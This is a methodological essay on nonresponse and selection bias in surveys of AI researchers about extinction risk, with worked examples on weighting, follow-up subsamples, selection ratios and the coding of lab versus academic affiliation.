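Weighting can also make up for a group that answered less often than the rest. Each respondent's weight is her group's share of the invited researchers divided by its share of the respondents. In the illustration above, industry makes up 28.2% of the invited researchers and 18.3% of the respondents, so each industry answer counts 1.54 times and each other answer counts 0.88 times.

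Suppose that 40% of industry researchers and 50% of the others are concerned, and that the respondents in each group are typical of that group. The unweighted survey gives 48.2%, which is only one percentage point too high, and weighting corrects it to the true figure of 47.2%.

Now suppose that concerned people in industry were more likely to answer, so 52% of industry respondents are concerned, although the true figure is still 40%. The weighted overall estimate is 50.6%, more than three points too high. The comparison between groups is off by 12 points, because the survey shows industry two points more concerned than everyone else when it is actually ten points less concerned. Weighting can't correct this because it multiplies every industry answer by the same 1.54, which leaves the concerned share of industry answers at 52%.

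A survey team with more detailed staff lists can also weight within a group. Suppose 100 people at a lab respond, 30 of them from safety teams, but the staff list shows that safety teams make up 10% of the lab. If 80% of the safety respondents and 40% of the rest are concerned, the unweighted figure is 52% and the weighted one is 44%. Weighting reduces precision slightly, to about that of an unweighted sample of 84 people.

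Weighting can correct for nonresponse only if it uses characteristics that the team knows for both respondents and non-respondents and that are related to people's risk estimates. Seniority had little effect on how the 2023 respondents answered the "extremely bad" question, so weighting by seniority would hardly change that result, even if senior researchers had answered far less often than junior ones. And if worried engineers outside the safety teams answer more often than unworried colleagues in the same teams, the team can't detect this from a staff list.

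### Getting more people to answer

Payment is one of the better remedies for nonresponse because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. Grace and colleagues found that paying people raised participation in their survey, and they settled on $50 each. Paying more may not help, since offering $100 in a trial in another round seems not to have raised the response rate and perhaps lowered it.

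A flat payment may also affect the two groups differently. Fifty dollars is worth more to a doctoral student than to an engineer on a lab salary, so it could raise the academic response rate without changing the lab rate. Researchers should therefore test incentives separately in each group. A larger payment or a charity donation might work better for lab staff, but the report should state what each group was offered.

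Reminders are cheaper. AI Impacts sent an advance notice and then many follow-up emails. Reminders help most with people who meant to answer but forgot, and less with people who decided not to. Lab and non-lab researchers should get the same number of reminders, on the same schedule and in the same neutral wording, because unequal reminders can create a difference between the groups.

Neither remedy is likely to bring a survey of 20,000 busy researchers anywhere near a full response. Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way round this in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946). The team first mails the questionnaire to everyone, then picks a random subsample of the people who didn't reply and spends heavily on reaching them. In their version, interviewers visited in person. The two sets of answers combine as

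estimate = response rate × respondents' figure + (1 − response rate) × follow-up figure

A survey team invites 1,000 staff at a hypothetical lab, and 150 answer, half of them concerned. The team then draws 100 of the 850 non-respondents at random and, with phone calls and personal letters, gets an answer from every one. Thirty are concerned. The estimate for the whole lab is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The original 150 answers had a similar margin of error, but their estimate was 17 points higher. The 100 randomly chosen answers improved the estimate more than several hundred extra volunteers would have.

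Some of the hundred will refuse again. Suppose 60 answer and 18 of them are concerned. Without making any assumption about the remaining 40, the team can conclude that the true figure for the lab is between 23% and 57%. That range is still wide, but narrower than the range of 7.5% to 92.5% before the follow-up.

The method depends on a high response to the follow-up, as Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's experience shows. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they surveyed several groups of AI experts and received answers from 170 of the 549 people they invited. They then picked 28 non-respondents and pressed them to reply, but only three did. This shrinks the worst-case range only from 69 points to about 62, and three people are too few to show whether the non-respondents thought differently. The idea was sound, and few later surveys of AI researchers have tried it, but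 a second email is probably not enough.

A better follow-up would be much shorter. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, but a follow-up needs only the extinction question, word for word, and a question about the person's employer. People may answer the extinction question differently when it doesn't come at the end of a long survey about AI progress. The team can measure that effect by also giving the short form to a random part of the original sample.

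Follow-up interviews are affordable. AI Impacts puts the cost of its $50 payments at around $100,000, and half of that would pay for 200 interviews at $250 each. To compare the groups, the team would split the interviews evenly between lab and non-lab researchers. If all 200 answered, and response rates and levels of concern were like those in the example, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 points.

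## Testing whether worried people answered more often

Without such interviews, there is only indirect evidence on whether worried researchers were keener to take ESPAI. Most of it supports AI Impacts' position on the level of the risk estimates, but it is much less useful for comparing labs with universities.

### Why concern can draw people in or keep them out

Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000) that each feature of a survey request makes a given person more or less likely to take part. The size of the effect depends on how much the person cares about the feature (its leverage) and how prominent the request makes it (its salience). A feature that the invitation barely hints at therefore has little effect, even on people who care about it a great deal.

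Participation in ESPAI could depend on people's views on risk for several reasons. Researchers who worry about extinction may welcome the survey, while those who find the subject dull may ignore it. Some people will recognise the organisers and either trust or distrust them, and others may refuse because they think the questions are slanted. Worry can also discourage people from answering. Someone who fears a race to build powerful AI might not want to supply forecasts that could intensify it, and a worried lab employee may fear trouble with her employer.

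Scientific American found three critics who had handled their invitations differently. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many came from what he called "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

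Only Dietterich's case is self-selection driven by concern. Van Erven dislikes the survey, but his answers are in the data. Mitchell's reason had nothing to do with extinction, though she suspects that such surveys attract junior people and people "keen to have their voices heard". The article also reports unease about AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a possible existential threat. A sceptic who looked up the organisers might have declined for that reason. With only three people, we can tell that these motives exist but can't estimate how common they are.

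### How much a given amount of selection matters

Let *p* be the true share of concerned people in a group and *q* their share among the respondents. If unconcerned people respond at a rate *a*, concerned people respond at a rate *ra*, where *r* is the selection ratio. Concerned respondents then make up *rap* of everyone invited, and unconcerned respondents make up *a*(1 − *p*). So *q* = *rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*), and solving for the true share gives

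*p* = *q* / (*q* + *r*(1 − *q*))

Suppose 15% of a group responds and 40% of the respondents are concerned.

| Selection ratio *r* | True share concerned | Response rate, concerned | Response rate, unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 19.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |

A ratio of 3 would be remarkable, because a third of concerned researchers would have to answer, compared with a ninth of everyone else. Grace and colleagues found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person they contacted, and the shortfall among industry researchers is similar. Seniority and employer affect how busy people are and how much they care about $50, so it would be odd if opinions about extinction, which the invitation didn't mention, affected response rates far more. A ratio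 of 1.3 or 1.5 is harder to rule out.

Ratios of that size are enough to cast doubt on the 57.8% majority who gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome in 2023. Setting *p* to 50% in the formula gives *r* = 57.8 / 42.2, or 1.37. At an overall response rate of 15%, the majority would disappear if 17% of the people who would say 5% or more had answered, compared with 13% of the rest.

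That calculation assumes that people who said 5% were as eager to take part as people who said 60%. Perhaps only those who said 10% or more were unusually eager. They were 38% of respondents, and another 19.8% gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Correcting for selection would then divide only the 38% by *r*. Those who gave at least 5% would remain a majority until 38/*r* + 19.8 = 42.2, where 42.2 is the percentage who gave less than 5%. That happens at about *r* = 1.7.

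If only people with a special interest in the subject were more likely to respond, no selection ratio would be large enough to explain why most respondents gave a risk estimate of at least 5%. Just 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If we assume that all of them gave at least 5% and exclude them, 53% of the remaining respondents still gave at least 5%.

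The majority could therefore disappear if even mild concern affects participation, but it would remain if only enthusiasts were unusually likely to take part. Even without a majority, a substantial share of the field would still be worried. The corrected share is 48% at *r* = 1.5 and 31% at *r* = 3.

### AI Impacts' replies

The strongest reply to the concern that worried people answered more often is that most people didn't know what the survey would ask when they decided whether to take it. The invitation did not make extinction prominent, and the payment gave people a reason to answer that was unrelated to their opinions.

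The emails did not fully hide the survey's topic, though. They named some of the organisers and linked to past surveys, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge recipients were increasingly likely to know about. AI Impacts says that people in the AI safety community are often aware of the survey and enthusiastic about it. A handful wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had received an invitation. Some of the people with the strongest views on the topic were therefore also the best able to guess it.

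Still, wider recognition doesn't seem to have raised the estimates. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts was hardly known. Authors at the four venues added in 2023, who were less likely to have seen the survey before, answered much like the others. Recognition should also be weaker among people with first degrees from Asia than among those with first degrees from the United States, yet the Asian group had a higher median on the extinction questions, at 10%.

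The evidence about logos is weaker. In 2022 AI Impacts sent some invitations with various combinations of the names and logos of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, and some with none. The logo combinations all had response rates of 8–9% before most of the reminders went out. AI Impacts sent the invitations in small batches, one after another, and changed other parts of them along the way, so, as it says, this was not a careful experiment.

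Even a careful version of this test would have measured the wrong thing, the response rate. A logo can change who answers without changing how many people answer. For example, if a survey invited 500 concerned and 500 unconcerned researchers under a plain letterhead, 45 of each might answer. Under the logo of an institute known for warning about AI, 60 concerned and 30 unconcerned researchers might answer. The response rate would be 9% both times, but the selection ratio would rise from 1 to 2. A better check would compare the risk estimates people gave under each letterhead.

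AI Impacts also relies on the 95% completion rate. It argues that if sceptics had avoided the survey because they guessed what was in it, many others would have left when they reached the questions on extinction. This argument has some merit, but the $50 payment gave respondents a reason to continue, so an irritated person might well have finished. Nobody skipped the "extremely bad" question, probably because the software required an answer.

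It is harder to rule out that worried people answered more often in the 2022 round. Only 73% of respondents finished that year, and 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. In 2023 the completion rate rose to 95% and that share fell to 38%. This pattern would appear if unconcerned people had dropped out more often in 2022. However, the averages on the direct extinction questions barely changed between the two years, which counts against that explanation.

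Completion rates also leave out anyone who looked at the survey and left without answering. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it and 492 answered nothing. They could see up to three pages before the software required an answer, and the third page mentioned extinction. Some of the 492 may have left for Dietterich's reason. But they are too few to matter much, since people giving at least 5% would still be a majority with the 492 included unless fewer than about 7% of the 492 would have given at least 5%.

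The other 15,189 people with working addresses, 82% of the total, never opened the survey, so completion provides almost no evidence about them. In 2024 AI Impacts included a link for people to explain why they were declining. Twelve people used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from "systemic problems".

Two out of twelve is 17%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 48%, and those who gave a reason may be unusual. AI Impacts thinks the true share is probably below 10%. If it is 10%, and if all of these refusers would have answered below 5% while everyone else resembles the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%. The majority would disappear if such refusers made up about 16% of non-respondents. That figure is within the interval, so the poll is too small to show whether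 the majority would hold.

Some other answers in the 2023 survey support AI Impacts' case. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". On another question, 39% said that faster AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% said slower progress would. A sample dominated by people worried about extinction would be unlikely to answer like this.

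### People who had thought little, and two tables that disagree

AI Impacts' last argument concerns how much thought respondents had given to the subject. The 10.3% figure counts only those who chose "a great deal", which is a narrow definition of interest. The next option down, "a lot", was described as "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic", and people with their own views may care enough to take a survey. According to the paper's appendix, 1,113 respondents, about 41% of the sample, chose one of these two options.

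The more persuasive evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. As AI Impacts says, someone who has barely considered a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. Enthusiasts therefore can't be the source of the 5% median.

But researchers who find talk of extinction silly have probably given it little thought too. If they recognise the organisers and delete the email, the low-interest respondents will be more worried than low-interest researchers in general. This argument therefore holds only if the vague invitation kept such people from guessing the topic.

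The paper's appendix also compares risk estimates by how much respondents had thought about the subject, but its figures conflict. In one table, 71% of the 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave an "extremely bad" outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought "a little" or "very little". If those figures were right, even a modest surplus of interested people would inflate the survey's results considerably.

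The 71% can't be right if the paper's other figures are. The next table gives the heavy thinkers a median of 5% for the same outcome, but a group in which 71% answer above 10% must have a median above 10%. The 71% also conflicts with the overall share. Of all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave at least 10%. The two groups in the first table would account for about 1,000 of them. That leaves fewer than 30 of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought "a moderate amount", or about 3%, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups that had thought less and more.

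The figures for "extremely good" outcomes conflict too. In the first table, 41% of the heavy thinkers put the chance of such outcomes above 10%, but in the second their median is 15%.

The most likely explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped, and that "greater than 10%" should read "at least 10%". With both corrections, the conflicts disappear. The heavy thinkers would be at 41% for an "extremely bad" outcome and the light thinkers at 34%, and the middle group would need to be at about 37%. This is only an inference from the arithmetic. The same numbers appeared in the paper's first release, so the journal didn't introduce the error. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised data, so anyone could recompute the table. Until someone does, the 71% is too doubtful to quote.

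The corrected version would be reassuring for the survey, because differences in response by interest cause little bias when interested and uninterested people hold similar views. If people who had thought a lot about the topic were twice as likely to respond as those who had thought little about it, and the middle group one and a half times as likely, removing that imbalance would lower the share giving at least 10% from 38% to only about 37%. The larger risk is that, among people equally interested in AI's future, the worried ones answered more often.

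### What other surveys can and cannot check

Critics sometimes point to a larger survey from University College London (UCL) that found little worry about extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 authors from a preprint server and invited 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024, without offering payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 people in their analysis are 4.3% of those invited, which is the source of AI Impacts' figure of 4%. Only 70% of those who started the survey finished it, which suggests that the $50 payment partly explains ESPAI's 95% completion rate.

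The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The most common was malicious use, at 10.6%. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list, with existential risk at 3.4%. Related worries had separate categories, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). These four shares add up to about 10%, which is the maximum share of respondents who mentioned any of them, because an answer could go into as many as three categories.

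The gap between UCL's 3% and ESPAI's 58% does not show that ESPAI attracted more worried respondents, because UCL respondents named what worried them most, while ESPAI respondents estimated how probable an outcome was. A researcher can put a 10% chance on extinction and still write "misinformation", because misinformation is already happening. In the same group of 100 people, 58 could give extinction at least a 5% chance while only three named it as their chief worry.

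ESPAI's own respondents show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling it a "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were set wrongly came seventh in a ranking by extreme concern. Few of these respondents might have named extinction if they had been asked the UCL question. We might therefore see the same UCL result whether ESPAI had a lot of selection bias or none.

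The surveys are a little more comparable on whether AI will do more good than harm. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, so up to 32% did not. But the ESPAI respondents were imagining machines that outperform people at every task, and the UCL survey's population was different because it included social scientists who study AI and scientists in other fields who use it.

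To measure ESPAI's selection bias, another team would have to put the same question to the same population but recruit people differently. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest. It also went to NeurIPS and ICML authors and asked for probabilities of the same five long-run outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that its median probability for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in every ESPAI round from 2016 to 2023.

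A median of 2% means that fewer than half of the 2019 respondents gave 5% or more. If opinion in the field was the same in 2019 and 2023, ESPAI's selection ratio would have to be at least 1.37 times that of the 2019 survey. The gap could also come from a real change of opinion, from the questions that preceded this one, or from a chance jump in the median. A modest selection effect in ESPAI would be enough to explain the gap.

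### What selection does to a comparison between groups

If worried people are twice as likely as others to answer the survey inside the labs (a selection ratio of 2) but equally likely outside them (a ratio of 1), two groups with the same views will look different. For example, if 30% of each group are worried, the survey will show 46% in the labs and 30% elsewhere.

The general rule is simplest in odds, meaning the concerned share divided by the unconcerned share. Selection multiplies a group's odds by its own *r*, so

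observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (*r*_lab / *r*_non)

In the example, 46% corresponds to odds of 0.86 and 30% to odds of 0.43, so the observed odds ratio is 2, although the true odds ratio is 1. If *r* is the same in both groups, it cancels out of the odds ratio, however large it is.

AI Impacts supposes that recognition of the survey is probably stronger in industry than in academia. It treats this as reassuring because industry's median was at least 5%, like the other groups' medians. That is a fair point about the level of concern, but the difference in recognition could complicate the comparison, because the groups may have differed in how many people could guess the topic.

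Safety researchers could cause a similar problem because they probably make up a larger share of a frontier lab than of a typical computer science department. AI Impacts argues that they are too few to affect the overall result, but they could still affect a comparison between labs and universities. Suppose they make up 15% of lab researchers and 2% of academics, and that in both groups 80% of safety researchers and 30% of the others are concerned. Suppose also that 45% of safety researchers answer the survey, compared with 15% of everyone else.

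| | True share concerned | Share among respondents | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | 37.5% | 47% | 1.5 |
| Universities | 31% | 33% | 1.1 |

Safety researchers behave the same way inside and outside labs, and so do other researchers, but the selection ratios differ because the share of safety researchers differs. As a result, the survey shows a gap of about 14 points when the true gap is 6.5. Weighting by safety work can correct for this, but not for lab employees who don't answer because they are worried. Their absence would push the lab ratio below 1 and make lab employees seem less worried than they are.

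A survey team can learn something about *r* by randomly sending half of each group the usual vague invitation and the other half one that mentions extinction risk. Suppose 40% of lab respondents are concerned under the vague invitation and 55% under the explicit one, while the academic figures are 40% and 45%. Mentioning the topic would then have multiplied the odds of concern among respondents by about 1.8 in the labs and 1.2 in the universities, which suggests that concern affects participation more among lab staff, although some of the change might come from the invitation influencing people's answers. If the explicit wording made little difference in either group, the vague wording probably didn't cause much selection.

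Without such an experiment, the team can at least show how much the gap depends on *r*. Suppose a survey finds that 45% of lab respondents and 40% of academics are concerned. If *r* is 1.5 in both groups, the corrected gap is 4.5 points, close to the raw gap of 5. If *r* could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.5 in each group independently, the true share concerned could be anywhere from 24 points higher among lab researchers to 15 points higher among academics.

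## Deciding who counts as lab staff

All of these corrections assume that each respondent is already in the right group. Sorting people is difficult because AI researchers often change jobs, and some work for a company and a university at once.

### Industry is much wider than the frontier labs

ESPAI's published comparison has no separate group for lab researchers. Its industry group includes both a researcher training language models at OpenAI and one forecasting demand for a supermarket chain.

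Lab staff are probably a small part of that group. For *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) chose one author at random from each paper at the 2022 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and read the CVs and web pages of 681 of them. About 30% had a company affiliation. Of those, 17% were at Microsoft, 10% at Alphabet (Google's parent company), 8% at Meta, and 6% each at Amazon and Tencent. Lab staff were therefore 18% of industry authors if we count Alphabet and Meta as labs, and 10% if we count only Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic would add a little. ESPAI's venues don't include ACL, so the shares at those venues may differ.

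Let *s* be the labs' share of industry respondents. Then

industry–academia gap = *s* × (labs − academia) + (1 − *s*) × (other companies − academia)

Suppose lab staff make up 18% of industry respondents (*s* = 18%), and the share of people who are concerned is 15 points higher at the labs than in academia. If other companies match academia, the gap between industry and academia is only 2.7 points. If the share at other companies is instead 3.3 points lower than in academia, the gap disappears. ESPAI's equal medians are therefore compatible with a large difference between labs and universities.

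The labs' share may also be falling because they publish less. Portfolio reports that the fourth ESPAI team thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented for this reason.

A survey team that wants a group made up only of lab staff has to list the companies that count as labs, and published lists differ. In their interview study, Field and colleagues counted five: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. When the Forecasting Research Institute counted 20 lab staff on its panel, its list of labs included Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, but not xAI. Neither list has a Chinese company, although 32% of the industry authors whom Abdalla and colleagues could locate worked in China. A team that invites authors worldwide has to decide whether to include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

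The team must also decide how much of each company to include. Google employs many researchers who have nothing to do with its most capable models. Counting all of them as lab staff repeats the problem with "industry" on a smaller scale.

### How ESPAI sorted people

In their check on non-respondents, Grace and colleagues made "best guesses from available public data" about where both respondents and non-respondents worked. This was the right choice. If they had used respondents' own answers and searched the web only for non-respondents, a difference between the two methods could have looked like a difference in who replied.

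The appendix that gives the industry and academic medians doesn't state the rule for sorting respondents into the two groups. AI Impacts mentions that the survey ended with demographic questions, so presumably respondents reported their own workplace.

The sample sizes elsewhere in the appendix leave some doubt. The breakdown of forecasts by region of first degree covers 1,609 people, far more than the 369 respondents whose details the team looked up, so it almost certainly uses respondents' own answers. The breakdown by citation count covers only 229 people. About 62% of all respondents contributed to that forecast, and 62% of 369 is 228, so the citation figures probably come from the looked-up sample.

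The workplace medians could be based on either self-reports or the looked-up sample. If 18.3% of respondents work in industry, as in the earlier illustration, self-reports would give an industry group of about 500 people, while the looked-up sample would give about 68, of whom only about 32 would have seen the general extinction question. An industry median based on 32 people would be weak evidence that the two groups agree.

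### Five rules and five hard cases

There are at least five ways to assign a respondent:

- by the byline, meaning the affiliation printed on a recent paper
- by main employer, meaning whoever pays most of the person's salary now
- by self-report, meaning the group the person picks
- by any lab post held on the day of answering, however small
- by the same test, but with a separate "both" group for people who also have a post elsewhere

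All five give the same result for most people. The table shows how they treat five harder cases, assuming the byline comes from a paper published last year.

| | Byline | Main employer | Self-report | Any lab post that day | With a "both" group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who spends one day a week at a lab | Either, or both | Non-lab | Her choice | Lab | Both |
| Doctoral student now on a three-month lab internship | Non-lab | Lab | Probably non-lab | Lab | Both |
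| Researcher who left a lab six months ago and kept her shares | Lab | Non-lab | Probably non-lab | Non-lab | Non-lab |
| Academic with a research grant from a lab | Non-lab | Non-lab | Non-lab | Non-lab | Non-lab |
| Lab researcher who joined a government institute six months ago | Lab | Non-lab | Non-lab | Non-lab | Non-lab |

The best rule depends on the reason for the comparison. Someone who thinks lab staff know more should care about access to unreleased systems. The intern has that access, and the two people who left had it until recently, but the academic with the grant probably never did. Someone who suspects that money affects the answers should care about the grant and the shares. None of the five rules covers these, so the survey has to ask about money directly.

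Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto from 2013 until he left Google in May 2023. In ESPAI's 2023 round, a researcher with the same job history could have been counted as Google staff based on a 2022 byline, but would have had no lab job when answering the survey in October 2023.

Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to the British government's AI Security Institute. Readers who treat his 50% estimate as an insider's view are applying a sixth rule, under which anyone who ever worked at a lab counts as lab staff. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in early September 2026 because of the danger he saw in AI, so a survey would have counted him as lab staff in August but not in October.

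Self-report has the advantage that respondents know their own jobs better than a coder does. But two professors with identical contracts may pick different groups, and some people won't give their affiliation, as happened in Bensinger's 2021 survey.

Financial ties to industry are too common to separate lab from non-lab researchers. Abdalla and colleagues found that 66% of faculty authors with information online had received industry funding, including 72% in the United States and 38% in Europe. Among student authors, 74% had held an industry scholarship or internship. Removing everyone with such ties from the non-lab group would leave few academics for comparison. Ties to frontier labs are rarer, though. Alphabet was the largest funder of faculty, with 18% of the tracked grants, followed by IBM, Microsoft and Amazon.

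### What bylines and databases get wrong

Large studies of AI publishing nearly always use the byline rule, because it is the only one a computer can apply to thousands of papers. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) matched affiliations to a registry of organisations to identify companies. It also compiled words that signal an academic institution, such as "university", "college" and "academy". Such a list would classify Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a company laboratory, as a university unless the registry match identified it as a company.

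Searching papers for a list of companies can also miss industry authors. Besides reading CVs, Abdalla and colleagues automatically searched 78,187 papers for the 100 largest technology companies on a stock exchange list, which left out OpenAI because it isn't publicly traded. The search found a listed company on 20% of ACL papers from 2019 to 2021. In the CV check, which drew one random author per paper, 30% of ACL authors in 2022 had a company affiliation. A complete search should find at least as high a share as the CV check, because every paper whose drawn author works in industry has at least one industry author. The years differ, but the search probably missed many industry authors.

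Even a correct byline may list one employer under several names. *Institutional cooperations in Austrian research* (2025) looked for authors in any field who had two or more Austrian affiliations at once. The records in Scopus, a large commercial database, contained duplicate entries in different languages, incomplete addresses and departments listed separately from their universities. Without cleaning, someone who listed her institute and her university separately could have seemed to hold two posts. Two researchers independently cleaned the whole dataset and then resolved their differences together.

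Studies of papers are a poor guide to how many AI researchers hold both lab and non-lab posts. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took affiliations from the PDFs of papers at leading conferences and identified the papers that involved both a university and a company. A paper can meet that test because a professor wrote it with a company engineer or because one professor listed two employers, and a survey team needs to tell these cases apart.

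Bylines are also slow to show a change of job. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) traced each author's career through the affiliations on successive papers. It used 10,381 institutions and classed about 81% of them as non-industry. Most of its analysis covers researchers whose activity is visible over five years. A researcher who leaves a university for a lab is recorded as having moved only when she next publishes, which may never happen if the lab keeps her work private.

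### How coding errors change the gap

Suppose that coding errors have nothing to do with opinion, so that the people in the wrong group have typical views for their true group. Let *a* be the share of coded lab staff who really are lab staff, and *b* the share of coded non-lab people who really are non-lab. The coded lab group's figure is then a mixture, *a* parts true lab and 1 − *a* parts true non-lab, and the other group is a mixture in the same way. Subtracting one from the other gives

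observed difference = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true difference

If *a* is 80% and *b* is 95%, a true gap of 10 points shows up as 7.5. A team that knows *a* and *b* can divide the observed gap by 0.75 to recover the 10, but it must also divide the margin of error by 0.75, so a margin of 6 points becomes 8.

*a* is easy to overestimate because lab staff are heavily outnumbered, so even a low error rate among the others puts many of them in the lab group. Suppose there are 100 lab staff and 1,000 others, and a coder recognises 90% of the lab staff and mistakes 5% of the others for lab staff. The coded lab group then has 140 members, of whom 90 (64%) are lab staff and 50 are not. About 99% of the coded non-lab group is correct, and the multiplier is 0.63, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.3 points.

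Errors of this kind also affect ESPAI's finding that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For example, if industry researchers made up 15% of respondents and 30% of non-respondents, the true ratio would be 50%. If the web searches recognised 80% of industry researchers and misclassified 5% of everyone else as industry, the measured ratio would be 59%. The true shortfall of industry researchers could therefore be larger than the published one.

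Random errors like these make a gap look smaller, but errors related to opinion can create one. Suppose a survey covers 100 people with lab posts and 400 without, and 40% of each group are concerned. The 100 include 20 professors with part-time posts, half of whom are concerned. If the survey lets people choose their own group, the ten concerned professors might call themselves academics, while the other ten choose the lab. The lab group then has 90 people, 30 of them concerned (33%), and the academic group has 410, 170 of them concerned (41%). The survey would show an 8-point gap between groups with the same views, and the formula could not correct it.

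### When coders disagree

If coders work from CVs and web pages, two people should sort the same respondents independently. Suppose they sort 200 people and agree that 20 are lab staff and 160 are not. They disagree about the other 20, and each coder puts ten of those in the lab group. Their 90% agreement rate overstates how reliably they identify lab staff, because most of the agreement concerns people who are obviously not lab staff.

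Cohen's kappa allows for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the coders achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each coder put 30 people (15%) in the lab group. If they had done so at random, they would have agreed on 74.5% of cases (0.15² + 0.85²). They agreed on 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61.

The lab group could therefore have from 20 to 40 members. Suppose 40% of the 20 agreed lab staff, 60% of the disputed people and 30% of the agreed non-lab people are concerned. If the disputed people count as lab staff, the concerned share is 20 points higher among lab staff than among non-lab people (50% against 30%). If they count as non-lab, the gap is about 7 points (40% against 33%).

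Abdalla and colleagues tested their coding by having another author relabel 20 of the researchers. The labels for current company affiliation matched for 17 of the 20, or 85%. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 97%. If 30% of the 20 were in industry and every mismatch was about whether someone had a company post at all, kappa would be about 0.64, close to the value in the invented example.

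Agreement was lower on ties that public pages record less well. The coders agreed 75% of the time on whether someone had ever worked for a company and 71% on whether they had done an internship. Most disagreements arose because one coder found a piece of information and the other didn't, perhaps because search engines ranked the pages differently for each of them. Having both coders check the same pages, or asking the researchers themselves, would help more than stricter definitions, which would not fix this problem.

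### When people leave

Even if every respondent's affiliation is coded correctly on the day of the survey, the comparison can mislead, because researchers move between the groups. Suppose 50 lab staff give an average risk estimate of 20%, and 100 outsiders give an average of 10%. If five lab staff whose estimates average 60% resign and join the outsiders, the lab average falls to about 16% and the outsider average rises to about 12%, even though no one has changed their estimate.

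| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff | 20% (50 people) | 15.6% (45 people) |
| Outsiders | 10% (100 people) | 12.4% (105 people) |
| Gap | 10 points | 3.2 points |

Nobody changed their mind, and the average over all 150 people is still 13.3%. But a reader who saw only the two gaps might conclude that lab staff and outsiders were coming to agree, or that the labs had become complacent. Medians would usually move less than averages, since losing the five highest answers shifts the middle of a group of 50 by only two or three places.

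Recruitment can have the opposite effect. If five outsiders averaging 40% had joined the labs instead, perhaps to work on safety, the gap would have grown from 10 points to about 13.

Coxon's resignation and the reasons Jeffrey Ladish gave for leaving Anthropic show that some people leave because of the risk. Others leave to start companies or return to universities, and their views may be typical of their colleagues'. Estimating the overall effect would require risk estimates from both people who left and people who stayed, preferably made before anyone resigned.

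A panel survey that questions the same people repeatedly can collect this. The team records each person's employer in every round, then calculates the gap twice, once by current employer and once by employer in the first round. In the example, the gap is 3.2 points by current employer and still 10 by first-round employer, so the whole change comes from people changing jobs. ESPAI draws a new list of authors for each round, so it can't separate changes of mind from changes of job this way unless it links the answers of people who took part more than once.

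Field and colleagues kept the four former lab employees in a separate category. Readers can therefore count the lab group as seven people or eleven, and can see which people account for the difference. Most survey teams could do the same with little extra work.

### A protocol for coding affiliation

The simplest remedy is to collect facts about each person's jobs and apply the rules afterwards. A short block at the end of the survey would be enough:

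- Which organisations pay you for AI work at present, and roughly what share of your working time does each take?
- Have you worked for any of these companies in the past five years? Please give the month you started and the month you left.
- Do you hold shares or options in any of them, or does any of them fund your research?

The list of companies should be dated, since the set of frontier labs changes. The team should also ask respondents at large companies which division they work in. Before looking at any risk estimates, the team should choose a main rule for deciding who counts as lab staff and publish it.

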